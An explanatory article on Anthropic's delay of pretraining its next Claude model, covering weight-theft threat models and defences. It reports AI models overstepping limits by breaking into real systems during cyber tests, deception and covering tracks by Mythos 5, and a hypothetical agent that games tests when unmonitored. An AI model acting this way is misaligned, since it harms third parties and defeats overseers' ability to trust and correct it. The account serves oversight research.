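# Why Anthropic delayed pretraining its next Claude model to January 2027: weight security, alignment and the meaning of "ready"

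## What Anthropic delayed and the reasons it gave

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing the development of AI. Much of the essay is an outline for federal legislation, but Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. His two main reasons were that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to make the model better aligned.

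### Pretraining, weights and alignment

A model such as Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that runs them. The weights start out more or less random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts missing pieces of enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights to make the next batch slightly better. Pretraining a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, occupies a huge cluster of chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

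Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it on their own machines and retrain it to drop any restrictions the developer built in. Weight security refers to measures that stop outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying or altering the weights.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages of training, together called post-training, shape its skills and behavior. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

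Alignment is how closely a model's own dispositions match what its developer intends. If a model tries to cheat on a coding task whenever it can, and a filter catches it every time, the filter works but the model is still badly aligned. Such filters are part of monitoring and containment, which detect or block harmful actions whatever the model is disposed to do. Misuse classifiers detect and block users' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, for instance with a cyberattack. Amodei's essay touches on all of these safeguards, and much of the confusion in the coverage comes from failing to distinguish them.

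### The wording of the announcement

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the central passage of Amodei's statement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" that training the next generation of models would "require a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining, primarily to gain time to improve the security around the weights and "the quality of its alignment".

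Anthropic applied this standard to training a model, whereas AI companies more often delay the release of a finished one. The delay had already begun when Amodei disclosed it, because pretraining was originally due to start in November and the essay came out on November 30. The word "primarily" allows for lesser reasons, but the passage doesn't give any.

He wrote that the delay did not follow any safety or security incident, or "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred", and that Anthropic acted "proactively". Earlier in the year, by contrast, Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that this pause covered some training environments and gave the company time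 to add real-time monitoring.

Pretraining could start in January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The Indian news agency IANS printed his full sentence in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic should lose somewhat less time than that, though. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research and development continues and will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Outside forecasters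 think the arrival of dangerous capabilities will be delayed by far less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days.

Anthropic is using the delay for security and alignment work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). For security, it is finding and fixing vulnerabilities, replacing outside software with its own, and setting up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models. For alignment, it is cleaning up its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the end of November the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

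The policy behind the delay goes back to September, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it now helped to build its own successors. He also argued that a July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, showed what misaligned models could do. He proposed "pacing", under which companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators check that they have done so. Pacing, he added, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

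Amodei held the same position in November, writing that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. One proposal would let the government block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". By delaying pretraining, Anthropic seems to be applying a version of that rule to itself, without a regulator to enforce it.

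### How the coverage rendered "alignment"

Amodei used the word "alignment", which reporters paraphrased in different ways. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, kept the term and defined it as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. IANS dropped the term and wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve "how reliably its models behave". A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), reduced both reasons to one, having more time to improve the model's "security guardrails".

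These paraphrases are tolerable for a newspaper reader, but they are imprecise. A company can make a model behave more reliably by watching it closely and blocking its bad actions, without changing its dispositions. Amodei listed alignment separately from monitoring and safeguards when he named the areas to which he was moving staff, which also included security, according to TechCrunch. So when he gave alignment as a reason for the delay, he probably meant that Anthropic wants the next model itself to turn out better, in addition to any improvement in the restraints around it. "Guardrails" is less accurate still, because the word usually means limits on what a model will do for its users, while weight security concerns who can copy the model.

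### Four other measures in the same essay

Amodei announced the delay alongside four other steps, each with its own object and its own reason.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models it had already trained because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Amodei put it in remarks quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve, but he didn't say how many weeks that would take. Rojas noted that models already on sale remained available, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

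Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and, in Amodei's words quoted by CyberScoop, "strengthened our monitoring and controls". Anthropic wanted stronger containment for this existing model before using it widely inside the company.

Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, meaning research aimed at making future models more able. The wait is meant to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and to slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer. He recommended 60 to 90 days for legislation, and the Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed the difference to commercial pressure. The wait starts when training ends,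 so for the delayed model it would come after the pretraining delay.

Finally, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They come from the teams that advance capabilities: reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models). According to Constantin, they include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, and they follow dozens of technical staff who made the same move in recent months. Axios reported that Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers after the summer's incidents, but those engineers are a separate group. Of the four measures, this one is the most closely tied to the delay, because postponing the run frees some of the people who would have worked on it.

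### Reports that merged the delay with the release pause

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, began its report by saying that Anthropic was "pausing the release of its latest AI model". It then described a delay to the model's public release and limits on employees' use of it, and applied the six weeks and the possible extension in January to both, which merged three measures into one. The same article quotes Amodei on release and internal deployment, but neither the six weeks nor January appears in those quotes.

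Anthropic has not begun pretraining the delayed model. Pretraining may start in January 2027, and post-training and testing would follow before any release. CyberScoop's account mistakenly describes a finished model that customers might get in January if the safeguards are good enough by then. It also confuses the reasons for two separate delays. Customers are waiting for existing models because of misuse classifiers, while Anthropic has not started on the next one because of weight security and alignment.

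Others made smaller mistakes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a single Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic had "put off releasing its next AI model". Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, has a headline that suggests the same thing, but its text correctly describes a delay to pretraining. IANS distinguished the training delay from the release pause but wrote that the unreleased systems had fallen short of the company's standards, whereas Amodei had said this of the classifiers. Even "paused", in the title of the LessWrong post, is imprecise, since the run had not begun. Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause, which its headline describes accurately. But a reader who saw only that headline and one about the training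 delay could easily think both described the same decision.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It treats the 14-day wait separately.

### What Anthropic did not disclose

Amodei did not name the model or say how large it would be. Rojas observed that Anthropic also had not said which day in January pretraining would start or when the model might launch.

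Amodei wrote that Anthropic required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. More significantly, he did not say what that standard was, how far short of it the company had been in November, what result would show whether the company had met it, or who would decide. The "we" who must be satisfied by January could be Amodei himself, a committee of executives or the board.

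## Protecting model weights against theft

Security researchers have a common scale for weight security, and Anthropic has published which thieves it expects to stop. These do not include a major state's intelligence service targeting Claude, which is the thief Amodei seems to worry about most.

### What counts as weight theft

Stealing a model's weights means copying the numbers themselves, without permission, onto machines the developer doesn't control. News stories about stolen AI are often about something else.

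Weight theft is often confused with distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The company doesn't obtain the stronger model's weights. It needs its own base model and chips, and the resulting imitation is good mainly at whatever the prompts covered. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. Securing Anthropic's weights would not prevent distillation, because anyone with an account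 can collect a model's outputs.

Anthropic's defenses against distillation therefore work on the outputs. The company described them in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make another model measurably better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. To prevent this, it shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what Claude writes between tool calls. When Anthropic tested these defenses by training base models on transcripts, the defenses clearly reduced the copying model's gains on coding and cyber tasks, but the biology results were mixed. The paraphrasing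 covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

Misuse through the product is a separate problem, in which a customer gets Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, to help with something harmful. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) collects cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026. People can also use a model without being customers. In April 2026, according to the same blogger, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks the key let them use Claude Mythos Preview without permission, though they did not take the model itself. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organizations, and it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning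 of it.

A model could also, in principle, copy its own weights out. The result would be the same as a theft, but the model already runs on the company's machines and may have legitimate access to its code and networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests this year, which makes the idea less far-fetched than it was. Limits on access and outgoing data hinder models as well as people, while background checks on staff only help against people.

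### Why a stolen copy is a lasting loss

Anthropic could cancel the contractors' API key, but it can't disable a copy of the weights on somebody else's disk. It also can't correct flaws it later discovers in the stolen model, see what the thief does with the model, or find out how many further copies exist.

A thief who stole the weights would also escape most of the safeguards. Misuse classifiers, logs and account bans are part of Anthropic's service, so they wouldn't apply to a model running on other servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the company's reason for concentrating on the weights. A thief would have "persistent and unfettered access", enough for the long series of exchanges that Anthropic thinks someone trying to make biological weapons would need.

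That leaves the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further, on examples in which it complies. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy the "likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning". So better alignment, the other aim of the delay, gives little lasting protection once a thief has the weights.

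The loss has limits. Running a frontier model takes expensive chips, though far fewer than training it took. The copy gets no better unless the thief trains it further, and newer models eventually overtake it. The thief also doesn't learn from the weights how Anthropic produced them.

A rival government that stole a single copy of the best American model could match American capabilities that same day, without paying for the training run. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that his primary concern was authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's and using them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. The theft would therefore be a serious loss even if nobody ever used the model to make a weapon.

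### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, and the security company Pattern Labs. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the capabilities they could bring to a single operation, and defines a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it would likely stop attackers of the corresponding class.

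| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | Rough means for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One skilled person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking institutions, in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
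| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale thus measures whether the thief fails. The report also recommends safeguards for each level, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, calls these benchmarks preliminary. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report. A company could put every recommended safeguard in place and still fall short of the level if its engineers had configured something badly.

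SL4 and SL5 may involve the same spy agency, but at SL5 it wants the weights more and assigns more people and money to stealing them. A company can therefore drop a level by training a model that is more worth stealing, even if its security stays the same.

*Threat Model*, a later technical account of systems at SL5, the top of the scale, adopts RAND's figures of about 1,000 people and $1 billion. It adds that these people would have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and access that their state had developed over decades. Its main example of who needs SL5 is an AI company close to fully automating its own research. It cites Amodei's estimate that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. If he is right, SL5 is the relevant level for the delayed model or the one after it.

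In July, RAND applied the framework to a different kind of secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to guard because they form a distinct digital object that a company can lock up. RAND describes its newer framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive, and the original scale is also descriptive in practice. Anthropic can use the scale to work out what it would take to stop a given attacker, but "better security" has no definite meaning until the company decides which attacker to stop.

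### How a thief would reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues counted 38 distinct attack methods in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the categories, starting with unauthorized code. An attacker can run such code through a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed even though a fix exists, or through a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The next category is attacks that use somebody's existing credentials, such as a password.

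Anthropic's 2025 report on its security groups the attacks into six routes, which together cover a theft from start to finish. The thief first needs some access to Anthropic's systems. To get it, they might infect an employee's laptop, trick its owner into giving up a password, tamper with outside software that Anthropic's engineers install, break into an office, coerce an employee, or find a badly configured cloud server. This initial access rarely leads straight to the weights, so the thief then has to expand it and finally get the data out.

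An outside thief must succeed at every stage, and defenders have a chance to notice at each one. This is the argument for using many imperfect defenses rather than a single strong one. Having many defenses helps less against an employee who already handles the weights, because they start at the last stage.

### The defenses and their gaps

The easiest defense is to give fewer people access to the weights. Most staff can do their work by sending prompts to a model and reading the answers, which doesn't require access to the weights themselves. A shorter access list leaves an attacker fewer people to trick, bribe or threaten. But the researchers who train and modify models need access, and so do the automated systems that load the weights onto chips, whose accounts an attacker can hijack just like a person's.

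Anthropic uses two-party approval for the people who remain on the list. An employee who wants access must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one employee's account can't get access with that account alone. Two employees working together still could, as could one employee whose colleague approves every request. A thief who exploited a flaw in the software that grants permissions wouldn't need an employee's help.

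A restricted computing cluster applies the same idea to machines. The operator keeps the sensitive model on a separate group of computers, removes software and connections that the work doesn't need, and admits few people. The extreme version is an air gap, meaning no network link to the outside. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights onto air-gapped networks. Somebody would then have to inspect every new tool and dataset on its way in, and a model on a fully isolated network couldn't serve customers over the internet. An air gap also doesn't remove the risk from insiders or from anyone else who can physically reach the machines.

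Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt model weights to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, reduces this risk by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a protected region of the hardware. A separate key service releases the decryption key only after the chip proves with a digital signature that it is running approved software. In theory, even data center staff then can't read the weights. But the protection depends on the chip maker's design, and researchers with physical access to machines have repeatedly extracted secrets from such regions. Nevo and colleagues recommended confidential computing in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 report lists encryption among its network security measures but doesn't mention encryption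 in use.

Checks on hardware and suppliers guard against thieves who get in through another company's product. Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors, scans the outside software that its own code relies on, and requires cryptographic signatures on the software it builds. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page on its voluntary commitments, vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must also undergo independent security audits. Anthropic is now going further by replacing outside software with its own code, which reduces the number of firms an attacker could subvert. But new code brings new bugs, and widely used software benefits from having many outsiders look for its flaws. Rewriting software also doesn't end Anthropic's reliance on other companies' chips and data centers.

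### Caps on outgoing data, with a hypothetical example

Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data to be its most unusual and experimental control. A frontier model's weights are very large, so if the machines that hold them can only send data out slowly, a thief who has beaten every other defense still needs a long time to copy them out.

Take a hypothetical model whose weights occupy 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time to copy them out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection, the copy takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon. With a cap of 1 megabit a second it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The defenders then have six months in which to notice a steady leak, and they can block it when they do. (Anthropic's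 2025 report gives neither the size of its weights nor the speed of its caps, which it described as preliminary.)

A thief can adapt to shorten the copying time. The cap has to apply to the whole system, because 50 separate connections at 1 megabit per second each would together copy the weights in under four days. The thief can also shrink the file. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 would reduce 185 days to about 46, with some loss of quality. An SL5 attacker plans in years and could wait even the full 185 days if nobody noticed the theft. But on Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, the stolen model would usually have lost at least half of that lead by the time a 185-day copy was complete.

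Anthropic must send weights quickly to the data centers where Claude runs, so a cap on outbound data won't usefully limit a thief who hides the theft inside an approved transfer. Servers that answer customers send out text all day, and the operator can't limit them to less than customers need. A cluster used only for training has no customers and can run under a much tighter limit, which is one good reason to combine caps with restricted clusters.

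Caps on outgoing network traffic don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Caps also do little to protect know-how, which takes up little data, or to stop a saboteur from altering the weights in place.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

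ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which the policy defines surprisingly broadly to include anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The employees best placed to steal the weights are therefore out of scope, although two-party approval makes theft harder for them. On RAND's scale, ASL-3 seems roughly equivalent to SL3 against outsiders and somewhat less against insiders.

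The policy left out the strongest attackers on the stated grounds that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This made sense in 2025, when the main worry was chemical and biological weapons, because a state that wants such weapons has its own scientists. The reasoning makes much less sense for a model that is valuable for hacking or AI research, since a state would gain a lot from stealing it.

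In 2025 Anthropic argued that it didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. The weight-security appendix of its August 2026 Risk Report still puts these attackers out of scope, according to the blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. But there Anthropic explained that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently defend against them.

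The appendix also gives three reasons why Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. Models improve faster than defenses, so attackers gain skill faster than Anthropic can respond. And as Anthropic makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to the most determined distillers.

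Anthropic listed ten controls in the appendix, including two-party approval, data caps, hardware security keys, lists of permitted software and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Encryption in use is not on the list. Six of the ten controls come with caveats that Anthropic redacted, and it didn't say which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help thieves, but readers can't tell whether the limitations are trivial.

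Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such teams at these two companies could extract the weights "without too much difficulty (if at great business and reputation risk)". Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, such as logging and approval for access, but the partners operate those controls themselves. The post doesn't demonstrate that such a theft is possible, and its author doesn't consider the arrangement especially reckless. Still, Anthropic's security can't be much better than that of the companies whose data centers hold the weights, and a foreign spy could as easily seek a job at one of them as at Anthropic.

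Amodei's November description of restricted clusters is the newest disclosure and the vaguest. He didn't say which attackers the clusters are meant to stop or give a RAND security level. ASL-3 already covers ordinary criminals, and isolated clusters and in-house software would be an expensive way to keep them out, so Anthropic is probably trying to improve its defenses against states and insiders. The clusters would have to be ready before pretraining starts, because every checkpoint is another copy to guard.

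Nobody outside Anthropic has published a measurement of how well these protections work. Independent assessors do evaluate the company's security measures, and outside professionals stage attacks on its systems. An earlier audit of the ASL-3 design led to what Anthropic called important suggestions. Anthropic also holds several security certifications, but these mostly show that a company has certain controls and follows its own procedures. They don't show how long a skilled team would need to reach the weights, whether anyone would notice, or how much data would get out first. Anthropic has fixed 18,000 security issues, but that doesn't show how secure the weights are, because the number of remaining flaws is unknown.

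Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to determine how well AI companies protect their weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). If Anthropic let an outside team try this on the new clusters and published the outcome, even in general terms, the public would have its first real evidence about the security reason for the delay. CyberScoop reported that the company's outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, already have "employee-like access" to its models, but studying a model with that access does not test whether someone could steal its weights.

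### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Those standards replace public-key methods, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign software, so the weaknesses are presumably in those older methods. If so, an encrypted file of weights on a disk should withstand a direct attack, because file encryption generally relies on other methods. The weaknesses would instead expose systems around the file, such as the exchange of keys between data centers, the signatures on software updates,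 and the signature with which a chip proves that it is running approved code. A state that had recorded encrypted weights in transit between data centers might also be able to decrypt them later. No coverage of the delay links it to this discovery, and Amodei, who gave his reasons five days before the joint statement, said that no incident lay behind them. Anthropic must have known of the weaknesses before announcing them, so a connection is possible but speculative. Anthropic now plans to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and pretraining could start in January, so the run may begin while some of the systems that guard it still use the older methods.

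## What alignment covers and how Claude models fell short in 2026

Amodei's other reason for the delay was that he wanted the next model to be better aligned. The public knows far more about Claude's alignment than about the security of its weights. Claude models broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and Anthropic published long analyses of why.

### Three ways to control a model's behavior

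Monitoring and containment can limit the harm a model does without improving its alignment. Misuse classifiers are also separate from alignment, because they address harm that starts with the user, and they can fail while the model's dispositions stay the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in the classifiers that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The lapse was serious, but it did not change Claude's alignment.

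A harder case is an agent (a model that works through a task on its own using software tools) that has to make a program pass its tests. It fixes the program whenever it detects a monitor, and otherwise rewrites the tests so that they always pass. Its record under observation would show no misbehavior, but it is still misaligned because it behaves well only while it expects somebody to notice. Misuse classifiers don't apply here, since no user has asked for anything harmful.

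This case matters in practice because a model is also being watched during an alignment test. If it can tell that it is in a test, a good score may show only that it behaves well in tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The incidents of 2026 involved nearly the opposite problem, in which models behaved badly while insisting that nothing around them was real.

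### The break-ins that Anthropic found in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar, and found three incidents within a day. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

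All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on weights, had built the practice environments. In its instructions, Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access. They had gone through their normal safety training but ran without misuse classifiers, which would have interfered with a test of hacking ability.

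Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the data in its practice target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In four runs it broke into that company's systems, where it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account. It noted in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

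Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI took it down. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security firms that examine new software in isolation. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials anyway, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then talked itself out of believing the internet was real.

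The third model was an internal research prototype that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. After its practice target shut down automatically, the model mistook the systems of unrelated organizations for other parts of the exercise and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it recognized that the company was real. Anthropic presented this in July as a hopeful sign, but when its researchers later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

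The earliest of these break-ins happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and it disclosed this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its practice target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going. The model then got into an outside system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic searched another 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

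### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw Mythos 5 act without permission in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

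AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it left behind.

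This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic and shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, although it wrote that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. Some of its prompts had wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, which may push a model towards breaking the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

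AISI's findings weaken one of Anthropic's reassurances. In its September assessment of its own four incidents, Anthropic stressed that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. That may be true of those incidents, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 covered its tracks, and at least one agent looked for partners.

Anthropic examined the British runs separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside an independent report by AISI. Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed on whether the newer models had benefited from better training or had merely noticed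 that they were being tested. If the models behaved better because they noticed the test, their results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, with some reason, that everything they could reach was simulated.

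By 31 August Anthropic had named two alignment faults in addition to the failure of operational security. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September the company also conceded that its July claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong, because it had relied on what Claude said it believed.

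Simple experiments led to the change of view. Anthropic took the outputs Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized signs of the real internet at about 1 percent of its steps. The model could read the evidence correctly but didn't do so in the middle of the task.

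The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and made the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 percent of the replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of those replays. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, better evidence should have changed what it did.

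Part of the problem was that Mythos 5 tended to continue a course of action once it had started. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness, in that it hardly considered whether it had permission to touch the company's systems. It had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of that made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the systems from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

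Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. It found no sign in its four incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal beyond the assigned task, and it believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. That is very likely true, but a sealed environment only removes the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defense fail, and Claude did not do so in these incidents.

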